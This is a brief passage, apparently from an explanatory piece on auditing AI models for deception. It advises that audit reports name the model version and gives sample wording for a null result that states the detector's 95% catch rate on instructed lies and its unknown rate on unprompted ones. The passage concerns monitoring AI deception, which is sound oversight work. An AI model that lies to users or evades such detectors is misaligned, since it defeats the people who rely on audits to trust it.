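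The wording at any grade should also name the model version, because Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during later training. If the auditor found no deception, the report could say: "We found no deception in 30,000 customer conversations, using a detector that caught 95% of instructed lies in tests. We do not know how many unprompted lies it would catch."
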